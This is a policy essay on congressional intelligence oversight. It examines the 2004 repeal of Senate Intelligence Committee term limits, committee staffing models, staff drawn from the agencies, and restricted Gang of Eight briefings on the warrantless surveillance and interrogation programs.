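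**A temporary seat carries little influence.** Taft thought the limit would downgrade the committee, because a senator who must leave after eight years cannot build seniority and will hesitate to join. He feared that senators would see it as one of the "dogs" among committee assignments. IC21 added that HPSCI offered members nothing for their districts and little they could talk about, and that a real chance of becoming chairman would make the seat more attractive.

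Zegart's figures on the share of SSCI members who also held top Senate posts suggest that the limit was not the main cause of the committee's low status. The share was high in 1987, when the limit was in force, and less than half as large in 2007, two years after the repeal took effect.

IC21's case for long tenure was also part of a broader argument that HPSCI should become an ordinary standing committee to make oversight less adversarial. Its staff thought advocacy for the agencies was legitimate and to some extent necessary, and noted that nobody worried about the armed services committees being too cozy with the military. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because reporters, rival contractors and soldiers' families can also watch the programs those committees oversee.

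### The repeal of October 2004

On May 4, 2004, SSCI voted unanimously in closed session for a provision in the annual intelligence bill to end the limit. Priest (2004), in *Intelligence Panel Votes To Abolish Term Limits*, called the vote an admission of the committee's own part in the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons. Mike DeWine, an Ohio Republican on the committee, spoke of "a tough learning curve" and the need for institutional memory. Jeffrey Smith, a former CIA general counsel, called the limit "a noble objective" that had "failed in practice".

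Priest's reporting shows that inexperience was only part of the problem. Several members admitted that the intelligence committees had not worked hard enough. In the fall of 2002, while Congress was debating going to war, no more than six senators read the agencies' 92-page estimate of the threat from Iraq. A newcomer could have read it in a day, including the agencies' disagreements, so longer terms would not fix this kind of neglect.

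Some members also had a personal stake in the vote. Three Republicans and one Democrat had reached eight years and were due to leave in January 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (2004). One was the chairman, Pat Roberts, who had joined in 1997. Their interest in staying does not make the argument for repeal wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people with nothing to gain.

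That summer, the 9/11 Commission recommended that members "serve indefinitely" so that they could build up expertise. This was part of a larger plan for a smaller committee, of perhaps seven or nine members, with more power over money.

The Senate adopted the easier parts. The Armed Services Committee, which had the right to review the intelligence bill, recommended deleting the provision on term limits. Trent Lott, the Rules Committee's chairman, then introduced a separate resolution, S.Res. 445, on October 1, and his committee approved it 12 to 0 four days later. The Senate added wider changes proposed by a bipartisan group of 22 senators, led by Mitch McConnell and Harry Reid, and passed the resolution 79 to 6 on October 9.

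The resolution abolished the limit by deleting the whole subsection containing it, which also removed the goal of replacing a third of the members. A later Congressional Research Service summary lists that goal among the resolution's provisions, but the text the U.S. Senate adopted deletes it.

S.Res. 445 also made SSCI a class A committee, the category for a senator's main assignments. In 1976, Taft had wanted a seat on SSCI to count against a senator's other assignments, so that members would have time for the work. Ribicoff objected that few would give up seniority elsewhere for a committee they would soon have to leave. Repealing the limit removed that objection, so the Senate could ask for a larger commitment. Members probably gained little time, though. Senate rules allow two class A committees per senator, with exceptions, and ten of SSCI's seventeen members already served on three.

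The resolution created an oversight subcommittee, required SSCI to report to the Senate at least quarterly, gave it sole power to report civilian intelligence nominations, and gave each member an aide of the member's choosing. The Senate also ordered its Appropriations Committee to set up an intelligence subcommittee, but the defense subcommittee, which would have lost control of the money, opposed the plan, and the new subcommittee was never created. Senators were more willing to lift the eight-year limit on their own service than to take power from colleagues.

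### The limit the House kept

The House ignored its own staff study and the 9/11 Commission on this point. In 1996 its rule allowed four terms on HPSCI, or five for the chairman and the ranking member. IC21 reported that the House had overridden the limit several times to keep experienced members, and that others had complied by leaving and coming back.

The House later exempted its committee's chair and ranking member from the limit. Under the version of Rule X in use during the 2010s, other members could serve in no more than four of any six successive Congresses, not counting any Congress in which they served less than a full session. The Speaker and the minority leader, who belong to the committee because of their office, also had no limit. In December 2018, the Congressional Research Service still described HPSCI as having an eight-year limit. Each new House adopts its own rules, so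 a majority can waive or rewrite the limit every two years.

The House version was stricter than the old Senate rule about when members could return. A representative who served four Congresses in a row had to stay off the committee for the next two, while the Senate's ban on "continuous" service set no minimum break. Orrin Hatch of Utah appears on the roster in the Senate committee's 1987 *Rules of Procedure* and was back on the committee ten years later.

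The House's exemption for leaders is harder to defend if the limit is meant to prevent capture through familiarity, because the chair and ranking member have the most private contact with agency directors. Directors have used private briefings to make a chairman share responsibility for an operation. The exemption does preserve experience where it is most useful. It allowed Adam Schiff, who joined HPSCI in 2009 and became ranking member in 2015 and chair in 2019, to stay until Speaker McCarthy refused to reappoint him in 2023.

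### Who would have left SSCI

In March 2009 SSCI began the most confrontational inquiry in its history, a study of the CIA's detention and interrogation program. By the end of that year, six of its fifteen members had served more than eight years. They were Hatch and five Democrats who had joined in 2001: Dianne Feinstein, Ron Wyden, John D. Rockefeller IV, Evan Bayh and Barbara Mikulski. Under the old rule the committee would have lost five of its eight Democrats, including its new chair, Feinstein, and her predecessor, Rockefeller.

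The three remaining Democrats were Russ Feingold, who had joined in 2006, and Bill Nelson and Sheldon Whitehouse, who had joined in 2007. The majority leader would have had to choose one of them or a newcomer as chair. The study might still have started. Feingold had cast the only Senate vote against the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that widened surveillance powers, so he might have been at least as willing to fight the CIA. But he lost his seat in November 2010, so if he had been chair, someone else would have taken over in the middle of the study. Feinstein led the committee for six years, until the study's summary was public. Under the limit, the study would probably have lacked a leader with enough time to finish it and enough standing to defend it.

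Applying the limit to other senators gives a less flattering picture of long service.

| Senator | Joined SSCI | Eight years up | What the senator did after that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pat Roberts (R) | 1997 | January 2005 | Chaired the committee until 2007, while the second phase of the Iraq inquiry stalled |
| Dianne Feinstein (D) | 2001 | January 2009 | Chaired the committee until 2015 and led the detention study |
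| Ron Wyden (D) | 2001 | January 2009 | Became the committee's best-known critic of secret surveillance |
| Saxby Chambliss (R) | 2003 | January 2011 | Served as vice chairman until 2015 and opposed the detention study's conclusions |
| Richard Burr (R) | 2007 | January 2015 | Chaired the committee until 2020, having opposed the detention study, and led the Russia inquiry |
| Mark Warner (D) | 2011 | January 2019 | Was vice chairman when the committee finished the Russia inquiry |

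Roberts is the clearest example of a drawback of repeal. The Senate had already voted to let him stay on the committee when he resisted examining how the president had used intelligence about Iraq. A new chairman in January 2005 might also have resisted, since he would have owed the post to the same majority leader, but he would not have been defending his own earlier decisions. Chambliss and Burr are harder to classify. They thought the detention study was unfair to the CIA, and that may have been their sincere view from the beginning.

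Some members count as evidence on both sides. Feinstein, who fought the CIA over detention, defended the NSA's phone-records program when Edward Snowden disclosed it in 2013. Burr, who took the CIA's side over detention, led an inquiry into Russian interference whose findings the president did not want. A term limit removes members at a fixed date regardless of their record, so its effect on any one inquiry depends largely on who happened to join when. It might still be worth having if long service makes members friendlier to the agencies on average, but six careers are too few to establish that.

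### Comparing the Senate and House

Both committees had limits before 2005, and both had mixed records. SSCI failed to question the agencies' work on Iraq before the war, then unanimously criticized it afterward. HPSCI wrote some hard-hitting reports in those years but tolerated late paperwork from the agencies. After 2005, SSCI completed the detention study and its bipartisan volumes on Russia, while HPSCI's Russia inquiry split into rival memos and reports. Taken at face value, this record suggests that SSCI, which no longer had a limit, improved relative to HPSCI, which still did.

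This is a crude form of difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the Senate after the repeal and subtracts the change in the House over the same period, assuming that the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. That assumption fails here because HPSCI's Speaker-appointed membership and larger partisan majority had no equivalent in the Senate, and the quarrels of 2017 would have divided HPSCI however long its members had served. Many of the members who fought over the Russia memos had already served a long time by the committee's standards.

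The repeal's effect is also hard to isolate because the Senate made several changes at once. The new power of party leaders to name the chairman and vice chairman, the personal aides, and the change in the committee's status all took effect on the same day as the repeal. Any of these could have made SSCI more or less independent, and there is no comparison case with one change but not the others. The repeal also had a gradual effect, because it mattered only as each senator passed the eight-year mark. It affected four members in January 2005 and five more in 2009, after party control of the Senate had changed.

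Two committees and one repeal are too few to separate the rule's effect from luck, even with a perfect measure of independence. Researchers would have more data if they studied individual careers, checking whether each member's questions and dissents grew milder over time and allowing for which party held the White House. Boland went from supporter to harsh critic of the agencies, the opposite of the change the limit was meant to prevent. Wyden has also become more critical in public over time. The two may be exceptions, but most of the evidence that could show this is in transcripts of closed hearings.

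## Committee staff: shared professionals or one aide per member

In 1976 Senator Taft predicted that busy senators would leave most of SSCI's work to its staff. Mary Sturtevant's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence: One Perspective* (1992), an article in a military intelligence journal, partly bore him out. It describes her job reviewing the CIA's budget for the committee. She had been a CIA analyst, and people in the agencies asked her about committee work as though it were very remote from their own.

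### Why members depend on staff

A senator on most committees can take a report home, mark it up and ask a professor about it. SSCI's members, according to Sturtevant, had to read classified papers in the committee's rooms, or in their own offices with one of its security staff present. An aide might also brief them aloud, but often "on the fly and without benefit of note-taking". The subject was technical enough to discourage all but the most persistent senators.

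The reading rules are much the same today. Under the SSCI rules in the Congressional Record, classified papers that leave the offices for committee business must return to secure storage overnight. Members can consult a register of every classified document the committee holds. Staff brief members before meetings and, if a member asks, list the relevant papers. Senators could find almost anything in the files, but few have the time, so in practice they learn mostly what an aide chooses to tell them.

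Staff also shaped spending decisions. Sturtevant wrote that a handful of them produced most of the detailed recommendations to cut, increase, end or even create programs, and that members then decided on these when they wrote the annual intelligence bill. This was "anathema" to some senior intelligence officials. She replied that staff proposed only what they believed members wanted, and that members made the final decisions.

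SSCI had only five people working full time on the budget, including the budget director. By her estimate, the intelligence and appropriations committees of both chambers together had about a dozen, to review programs that employed tens of thousands of people. They could normally look at a program once a year, through a briefing or a set of written answers. New projects got most of the attention, and the great majority of continuing programs went unexamined, so an abuse inside a long-running program would have been easy to miss.

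Like members, staff depended on the agencies for nearly all their information. A larger or more loyal staff can ask better questions, but it still has to direct most of them to the program.

### The two models and the rules

A legislative committee can have a shared professional staff that serves the whole committee, including members of both parties, or designated staff, who are aides chosen by and answerable to individual members. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission recommended a shared, nonpartisan staff for intelligence oversight.

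By 1992 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (SSCI) had both a shared "core" staff and fifteen "designees", one for each senator. An SSCI record of a joint hearing in the 1991–92 Congress lists 41 staff members as present, so the core staff there, clerks included, probably numbered fewer than thirty. The temporary Church Committee had employed 135 people for a single investigation.

In October 2004, three months after the commission reported, the Senate strengthened the designees' position with a resolution requiring SSCI to hire one "designated representative" for each member, chosen by that member. The resolution also provides extra money for these aides and office space in the committee's rooms. This was the opposite of what the commission had advised, although CNAS lists designated staff among the commission's proposals that SSCI adopted. With seventeen voting members, SSCI now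 needs seventeen such aides in addition to any other staff.

The resolution also gives the chairman control of no more than 60 percent of the committee's personnel money and the vice chairman at least 40 percent. The minority can therefore pay for its own staff even if the chairman objects to them.

HPSCI members have no designated aides. The committee's rules let the chair hire and dismiss the majority's staff and the ranking member do the same for the minority's, so the other twenty-five members have to rely on staff who work for one of those two. The table compares the arrangements in force for the 2025–27 Congress.

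| Question | SSCI | HPSCI |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the main staff? | The chairman and vice chairman jointly, or a committee vote | The chair for the majority, the ranking member for the minority |
| Whom do they work for? | The committee as a whole | The chair or the ranking member |
| Does each member choose an aide? | Yes | No |
| Who decides which staff see the most restricted programs? | The committee and, under its direction, both parties' staff directors | The chair, consulting the ranking member "when applicable" |
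| Who directs staff on security? | The staff director, with the minority staff director sharing supervision of the offices | The chair, for both parties' staff |
| Must the staff include auditors? | Yes | The staff rule does not require it |

Under HPSCI's rule on restricted programs, the ranking member could get access to a very secret program while the chair decides that none of the minority's staff needs to know about it. The ranking member would then sit through a technical briefing with nobody to check the figures or draft the next question.

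The resolution gives SSCI's designated aides the same access as other committee staff "as determined by the Chairman and Vice Chairman". Those two could therefore agree to keep a troublesome senator's aide away from certain files, though the senator could still read them in person. Designated aides also need clearances from the executive.

### What a shared staff does well

A shared staff can learn a great deal about programs across agencies. Sturtevant described a former budget director's advice to "look at the seams between budgets", where agencies duplicate each other's work or overlook something they need. In airborne reconnaissance, for example, at least four military services, four national intelligence organizations and several law-enforcement agencies had programs for sensors or aircraft. The staff liked to ask a program's manager whether he knew about a similar one at another agency,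 and managers knew less often than readers might expect. Few officials inside the agencies could see enough budgets to ask that question.

The arrangement also discouraged partisan quarrels. The majority and minority staff directors ran one staff meeting together, and their staffs sat side by side. The chairman at the time often said that the committee had never split purely along party lines under him. SSCI's current rules keep part of this design by requiring staff to help the minority write its dissents as fully as they help the majority.

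Shared staff may in practice work for the committee's leaders. A senior SSCI staffer told Loch Johnson that "oversight is driven by the chairman". In an earlier study by Joel Aberbach, two-thirds of the senior congressional staff interviewed thought chairs had the major influence over oversight decisions. SSCI limits the chairman's power by giving the vice chairman a share in staff appointments, but that protects a senator only if one of the two leaders shares her concerns. If both admire a program, a senator who doubts it has to rely on goodwill to get staff time.

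Most members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy apparently did not know that William Borden's staff was compiling a secret history of the hydrogen bomb. An aide who answered to a skeptical member might have noticed, and would have had a reason to tell that member.

### What a member's own aide adds

Schuman (2014), in *Congressional Oversight of National Security Reform Agenda*, proposed giving each HPSCI member an aide the member could hire and fire. Schuman was policy director at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington and wrote for several organizations. He argued that members need to trust the advice they receive, and that ordinary members had less support than the chair and ranking member. With their own aides, they could pursue subjects the leaders had neglected.

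Giving each member an aide would probably help dissenters in the majority party most. The ranking member has staff to help challenge the chair, and other minority members can usually hope for that staff's help. A majority member who doubts a program her chair supports has no staff to turn to, and her vote is the one most likely to change the outcome.

Designated aides might divide a committee into small rival camps, as critics worry, but the House Intelligence Committee split badly without them in 2018, when each party used its own staff to build a one-sided case about the surveillance of Carter Page. Designated aides would have made it easier for a member to check her own party's version against the files.

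Aides can work across party lines when members want them to. In the Daily Herald's *House Speaker Johnson plays dangerous game of politics with intelligence agencies*, a former SSCI counsel appointed by a Democratic senator recalls Barry Goldwater, a Republican, asking him a question at a classified hearing. When the Republican staff director began to answer, Goldwater cut him off. This is one man's fond memory of a job he was proud of, and it is better evidence about Goldwater than about the staffing rules.

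Personal loyalty can also be a liability. When Porter Goss left HPSCI's chair to run the CIA in 2004, he took four of the committee's staff with him. In the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Newcomers' Chokehold on the CIA*, an old colleague of his complained that the four were still behaving like political advocates and seizing decisions that belonged to others. They had been the chair's staff rather than designated aides, but an aide who owes the job to one member could do the same.

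One aide also cannot follow all the intelligence agencies. According to Sturtevant, only three of the fifteen designees had even part-time responsibility for reviewing national intelligence programs in 1992, compared with six core staff. The designees also did other committee work and answered to the two staff directors as well as to their senators. They supplemented the specialists, and a committee with only designees would probably have lost the ability to compare budgets across agencies.

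CNAS gave three reasons in 2019 for doubting that the Senate's system would work in the House. Representatives serve short terms, which leaves less time for members and aides to build a working relationship. HPSCI is larger, so its staff would be harder to manage. And the House showed little interest.

The objection about short terms is weak, since most representatives win re-election and HPSCI's own limit allows four terms. Size is a more serious problem, because the committee has grown from 22 members to 27 since the paper appeared, and 27 more aides would need desks, supervision and access to secrets. On access, though, CNAS itself saw no credible evidence that clearing a few dozen more congressional staff would do undue harm, if they went through the same checks as executive officials. The House's lack of interest may be because the chair and the ranking member would lose the most influence.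 HPSCI could adopt the change when it writes its rules in January 2027, if the House provided the money.

Recent evidence on how SSCI's designees perform is thin, partly because of the committee's secrecy rules. Staff may not discuss "either the substance or procedure" of its work with outsiders, even after they leave, unless the committee allows it. In 2013 the news site TPM interviewed SSCI's former general counsel about how classified oversight worked. The committee called her remarks "committee sensitive" and said they should stay private, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013), which contrasted this with the candor of twenty years earlier. Schuman wanted HPSCI's staff to be free to discuss procedure, which would let outsiders compare the two models without learning secrets.

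### Staff who came from the agencies

Neither model determines where the staff come from. In *Spooks on the Hill*, an analysis published by the newspaper group McClatchy in September 2017, Tim Johnson and Ben Wieder reported that at least a third of the two committees' professional staff, and perhaps far more, had worked for the agencies the committees oversee. Loch Johnson had earlier found that a majority had such careers. The findings are compatible, since McClatchy gave a minimum, but they come from different periods and may count different jobs.

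There is a strong case for hiring former agency employees. They can recognize a former colleague's misleading answers, they know how an agency hides an awkward program in a budget table, and they tend to have clearances already. Sturtevant knew the CIA from the inside, but her article does not read like a defense of it. She complained that the staff had limited access to information and struggled to learn enough about continuing programs, and she treated outdated projects in the agencies' budgets as "a ready source of reductions".

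Still, most of her examples of good oversight are about efficiency, such as duplicated aircraft and slow planning, and she closes by claiming that the process "benefits U.S. intelligence". This is partly because her subject was the budget. But a loyal professional would also define the job this way, and a staff made up largely of such people might be quicker to spot a wasteful program than one that should not exist. Kwak's theory of cultural capture would predict that gap, because former officials start out sharing the agencies' outlook.

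The counts show where staff had worked, but not whether former officials asked easier questions than colleagues hired from law firms or universities. A useful study would compare the cuts, inquiries and objections that each group proposed, but the committees keep the necessary files closed.

Staff ties to contractors raise a similar concern. The Intercept's *Lobbyists for Spies Appointed to Oversee Spying* (2015) reported that SSCI had recently hired a former lobbyist for Orbital Sciences, a company selling space-based military and intelligence services. He served members of both parties. Rules that make staff neutral between parties don't address their ties to companies a program pays.

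### Possible remedies

**Cooling-off periods** would keep new staff from overseeing their former agency for a few years. Neither SSCI's rules nor HPSCI's rule on staff requires one. HPSCI also counts employees on loan from agencies as committee staff. An employee on loan expects to return to her agency, which will decide her next promotion, and barring her from reviewing its programs would cause the committee little disruption. A short ban for permanent staff would not be very disruptive either, because they could review other programs first. Sturtevant, for example, reviewed tactical military programs before she took over the CIA's budget.

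Limits on where staff can work after they leave are harder to design. Federal law restricts senior congressional staff from lobbying their former committee for a year, but it does not stop them from joining an agency they oversaw. A long ban on such moves would remove a reason to go easy on a future employer, but it would also deter able people from taking the committee job, since few other employers need their expertise.

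**Outside technical experts** could bring knowledge that did not come from the program, which former officials lack. This would matter even more for AI, where much of the expertise is in private companies. SSCI's rules make it difficult to bring them in, because consultants count as staff and need both clearances and either the joint approval of the chairman and vice chairman or a committee vote. Under the rules, the committee must also rely on full-time employees as far as practicable. A single senator therefore cannot bring in an expert whom the leaders distrust. Letting the minority, or any five members, nominate one would fix that. The choice of expert matters as much as the clearance, since Borden's staff consulted many scientists, most of whom wanted the bomb.

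Auditors can check an agency's claims against its records. SSCI must keep an audit unit led by staff qualified under accepted auditing standards. Both the chairman and the vice chairman must approve each audit, which prevents partisan audits but also lets either of them veto one. If either leader could authorize an audit alone, an agency's allies would find it harder to block.

Congress also has support offices that serve all its members. The Government Accountability Office audits most of the government, but a 2011 directive from the DNI generally keeps it out of core intelligence matters such as collection operations and funding. The Office of Technology Assessment studied technical questions for Congress, including missile defense, until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. A similar office, with its own cleared scientists and no career ties to the agencies, could advise a member who distrusted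 both the program and her own committee's staff. The law would have to guarantee that office access to the program.

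## Briefings for eight leaders only: the warrantless surveillance program

A legislator cannot get help from aides or outside experts if she may not tell them what she knows. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president may inform only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the two party leaders of the Senate, and the senior member of each party on SSCI and HPSCI. The administration of George W. Bush used such restricted briefings, often for only four of the eight, to tell Congress that the NSA was intercepting Americans' international communications without warrants. When the press exposed the program in December 2005, Bush cited the briefings as proof that his power was checked.

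### The law on limited notice

Congress first required notice of covert action in 1974, in the Hughes-Ryan amendment, which barred spending on a covert action unless the president gave Congress a finding, a formal statement of why the action was important to national security, according to the Congressional Research Service. As many as eight committees received the reports. In 1980 Congress limited the reports to the two intelligence committees and let the president restrict advance notice to the eight leaders. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan approved arms sales to Iran in a finding that told the CIA not to inform Congress at all. Congress rewrote the rules in 1991, after the Iran-contra affair.

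The current rules are in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. A covert action is meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must normally report a written finding to both committees before the action starts. He may report it to the eight leaders alone if he determines that this is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The law doesn't define those circumstances, and the president appears to have sole discretion over them, according to *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service memorandum (Cumming, 2006).

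The definition of covert action excludes activities whose main purpose is to collect intelligence. The executive must keep the full committees informed of those activities, and Congress deliberately confined the Gang of Eight procedure to covert action in 1991. Officials have nevertheless given restricted briefings on sensitive collection programs to the four committee leaders, the "Gang of Four". The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) found no basis for these briefings in statute or in either committee's rules. The leaders accept them, and nobody takes notes or keeps a record.

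| Form of notice | Who receives it | What it covers | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Both intelligence committees | All intelligence activities, including covert action | Reports of significant changes and failures |
| Gang of Eight | Eight leaders, plus any others the president adds | Covert action in extraordinary circumstances | Written reasons, and a review every 180 days |
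| No advance notice | Nobody at first | Covert action | A full report to the committees "in a timely fashion", with reasons |
| Gang of Four | The four committee leaders | Usually sensitive collection | Nothing in statute |

In 2010 Congress amended the law to require the written reasons and the 180-day review, despite a veto threat that President Barack Obama did not carry out. Every 180 days the president must either open the finding to all members of the committees or send the eight leaders a new statement of why he cannot. He must also give the other members a general description of the restricted finding and record the date each leader learned of it. The committees can demand the legal basis for any covert action.

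These amendments help ordinary members, who can at least ask about a secret once they know it exists. But the president decides whether to extend the restriction, and he justifies his decision only to people who already know the secret. The amendments also do not change Gang of Four briefings on collection programs.

### What the leaders heard about the surveillance program

After the September 11 attacks, CIA director George Tenet asked Michael Hayden, then head of the NSA, whether his agency could do more against terrorism. Hayden replied that it could not under its existing authorities. In October 2001, President Bush authorized the NSA to intercept international communications without a court order if it had a reasonable basis to conclude that one party was linked to al-Qaeda. The authorization also covered other activities, including the collection of telephone records that Congress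 later debated. Bush renewed it about every 45 days.

The fullest public account of the briefings is the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), which the inspectors general of five agencies wrote on Congress's orders. Hayden and White House officials gave Congress its first briefing on October 25, 2001, to Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi from HPSCI and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby from SSCI. By the NSA's count, its directors gave about 49 briefings to members and staff before the program ended in January 2007, and 17 of them came before the press reports of December 2005. The average was about one briefing every three months while the program was secret and more than two a month afterward.

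The count doesn't show how much any one leader heard. Senator Rockefeller became SSCI's vice chairman in January 2003, but his staff told UPI (2005) that he was not briefed on the program until July 17. That day he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult staff or counsel, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities". Media Matters (2006), a liberal press-monitoring group, reprinted the passage when it defended him against a suggestion that he had hidden his knowledge of the program.

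Rockefeller kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices. He later said that nobody had addressed his concerns and that he didn't know whether Cheney had read the letter. In NBC News' *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel*, he said of the rule on such briefings, "You can't discuss it with anybody as long as you live."

Jane Harman, HPSCI's ranking member, described the same conditions in a letter to Bush. She wrote that members of the Gang of Eight could not take notes, seek their lawyers' advice or discuss the issues with colleagues on their own committees (Harman, 2006). She called the failure to brief the full committees "a continuing violation" of the National Security Act, because the program collected intelligence and was not a covert action. Cumming reached a similar conclusion in more cautious terms. According to the Federation of American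 Scientists, Mike DeWine, a Republican on SSCI, also saw no statutory role for the eight leaders outside covert action.

The administration had some legal support in the "due regard" exception, which Senate drafters had explained in 1980 as letting officials, in "extremely rare circumstances", withhold sensitive aspects of collection programs from the committees. That explanation fits withholding a technical detail or a source's identity much better than withholding the existence of a program that ran for more than four years.

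But Pat Roberts, SSCI's Republican chairman, told The Washington Times (2005) that he could not recall Rockefeller, his vice chairman, objecting at the many briefings they attended together. He said Rockefeller had often expressed "vocal support" to Cheney, most recently two weeks earlier. The letter proves that Rockefeller had doubts in July 2003, but it doesn't show what he said at briefings over the next two years. Hayden told the inspectors general that no member ever suggested stopping the program. This may also be true, since Rockefeller's letter raised concerns and asked for more information but did not demand that the program stop.

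### The meeting of March 10, 2004

The sharpest dispute over what the leaders had agreed to concerns one afternoon. By early 2004, new lawyers at the Justice Department had concluded that parts of the program had no legal basis. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the program in his place. Bush's authorization was due to expire on March 11.

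On March 10 Bush told Cheney to call in the congressional leaders and explain the impasse. All eight came to the White House Situation Room late that afternoon. The White House invited nobody from the Justice Department, so the leaders heard about the department's objections from the officials who wanted to overrule those objections.

Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, wrote in his notes that individual leaders had expressed "thoughts and concerns". He told the inspectors general that the consensus was nevertheless to continue. In July 2007, as attorney general, he testified that the leaders thought the activities should go on, "at least for now". Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, the former Senate Democratic leader, promptly denied it. Pelosi's office said she had made her disagreement clear.

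The inspectors general did not interview any of the leaders about the meeting, which they considered outside the scope of their review, and no neutral record of it is public. Both sides could be reporting honestly. Officials who expect resistance and hear only worries may believe they have consent, while a leader who voiced a worry may remember it as an objection. The briefing had no written minutes or recorded vote, either of which would have settled whether the leaders consented.

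On the evening of the meeting, Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, went to Ashcroft's hospital room to ask for his signature. Gonzales said he might have told Ashcroft that officials had met the congressional leaders "to pursue a legislative fix". Ashcroft refused and pointed out that Comey was the acting attorney general. Bush renewed the program the next morning on Gonzales's certification alone.

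Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and several colleagues then prepared to resign. On March 17 Bush modified the program and ended some of the activities that the Justice Department considered unlawful. Congressional leaders had not achieved this in two and a half years of briefings, but a few executive officials did so in a week. The officials had read the legal opinions and could consult one another, and their resignations would have been public even if their reasons were not.

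### How a restricted briefing turns into consent

These events show how the conditions of a briefing alone can implicate a leader who never approved the program, even if the briefers don't intend it.

Officials choose when to brief a leader on the program, usually after it has started. She can hardly refuse to listen, because hearing secrets is part of her job. Once briefed, she can no longer say she didn't know about the program.

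She then cannot check what she has heard, because the only people in the room who understand the program are its managers. Even senior officials with far better access were misled, so a legislator with no documents or notes was unlikely to do better. Ashcroft, for example, wrote in May 2004 that he had been certifying the program on the basis of a "misimpression" of some of its activities.

She also cannot ask anyone who might spot a mistake. The Justice Department's experience indicates how much this matters. Until 2003 the White House let only one lawyer in the department's Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, work on the program, and his superior did not know about it. When two more lawyers gained access, they soon found serious flaws in his legal analysis. Yoo had argued that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires court orders for such surveillance, did not apply in wartime.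 He had not mentioned a section of the same act that allows surveillance without a warrant for just fifteen days after Congress declares war. That section was public law, so a committee lawyer could have found it quickly if a leader had been free to ask.

Harman's letter gives some support to the opposite view, that leaders could have done more on their own. She had received briefings on secret programs since 2003, yet she wrote that she had reviewed the law and "now" believed the practice illegal, though the statute she quoted had been available to her all along. But few legislators interpret statutes without a lawyer, and the White House had chosen the restrictions.

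A leader who has doubts anyway must keep them private. SSCI's procedure for publishing classified information begins with a committee vote, and most of the committee had never heard of the program. To start the procedure, Rockefeller would have had to break the rule he wanted the committee to examine. The White House can ignore a private objection with almost no consequence, because no one else in Congress would know.

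Finally, when the secret comes out, officials name the leader as someone who knew. The day after the *New York Times* published its story, Bush said that his administration had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times. Rockefeller complained that the White House had "implied implicit consent". Arlen Specter, a Republican who had once chaired SSCI, said that legislators in that position are informed but "not consulted". Leaders could also face criticism themselves. *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller*, a post on the site of the conservative magazine *The American Spectator*, called Rockefeller the "probable source of many leaks" after he released a letter about a program that the president had already acknowledged.

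Objecting becomes harder with each briefing, because a leader who objects at the tenth must explain her silence at the previous nine. That silence also gives her a reason to hope that the program never becomes public, so she ends up sharing the program managers' interest in secrecy even if she dislikes the program.

Roberts thought this picture absurd. He accused Rockefeller of "feigning helplessness" and argued that a senator has "significant tools" for influencing the executive, such as objecting to the chairman or to the vice president in person. He had a point, because the Gang of Eight includes the people who decide what reaches the floor of each chamber. A Speaker or Senate leader who objects strongly can make trouble for a president without explaining why. In 2004, according to press reports, Pelosi's objections helped persuade the administration to scale back a secret plan to influence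 Iraq's elections. But this kind of pressure works best when the party leaders themselves object, and in 2004 Bush's own party held both chambers, while Rockefeller could offer only a letter.

Briefing more members would not have guaranteed tougher oversight either. In February 2006, when the program was already public, SSCI was due to vote on whether to investigate it. Senator Rockefeller's office complained that Roberts had blocked the vote with a procedural maneuver. A committee that knows about a program can still decline to investigate it, though its members have to do so in front of one another.

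### The interrogation briefings of 2002

The CIA's interrogation program followed the same pattern and left an even more confused record. The agency began waterboarding a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, in August 2002 without first consulting anyone in Congress. It briefed Goss and Pelosi in early September and Graham and Shelby later that month. Most members of the two committees learned of the program's methods only in September 2006, on the day Bush publicly acknowledged that the CIA had been holding prisoners in secret.

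In 2009 the leaders disagreed about what they had heard. According to a list of briefings that the CIA released, Pelosi learned in September 2002 of techniques that interrogators had already used. She said officials had told her that waterboarding was legal but not in use. Goss remembered that officials had described the techniques fully and that no one had objected. Graham checked his detailed notebooks against the four dates on which the CIA claimed to have briefed him, and the agency conceded that three of those briefings had not taken place.

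The dispute helped the CIA regardless of whose memory was right, because for several weeks people in Washington argued much more about what Pelosi had known than about what the interrogators had done. Harman was in a stronger position because she had written to the CIA in February 2003 to ask whether the president had approved the methods and to urge the agency not to destroy its videotapes of interrogations. The agency destroyed them in 2005. Her letter, like Rockefeller's, later protected its writer's reputation but had no visible effect on the program at the time.

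The 2010 amendments address some of these problems. A president who uses the Gang of Eight procedure must now record who learned of the finding and on what date, so an argument like Graham's should not arise. The record need not include what the officials said or how the leaders replied.

### Leaks, speed and danger

The case for limited notice is strongest when a single leak could kill someone. The negotiators who wrote the 1991 law intended limited notice for covert actions of "such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know. In January 1980 the CIA smuggled six American diplomats out of Tehran by disguising them as a film crew, and the Carter administration did not tell the committees beforehand. A committee hearing in the days before the rescue would probably have added little, and a careless remark might have gotten the diplomats killed.

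The surveillance program differed in nearly every relevant respect. When Hayden received Bush's first authorization, he explained it to 80 or 90 NSA employees in a conference room. Briefing every member of both intelligence committees would have added about three dozen people, and many more government employees learned of the program over the following years. The known leak did not come from the congressional leaders. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later said he had contacted the *New York Times* because he believed the program was illegal.

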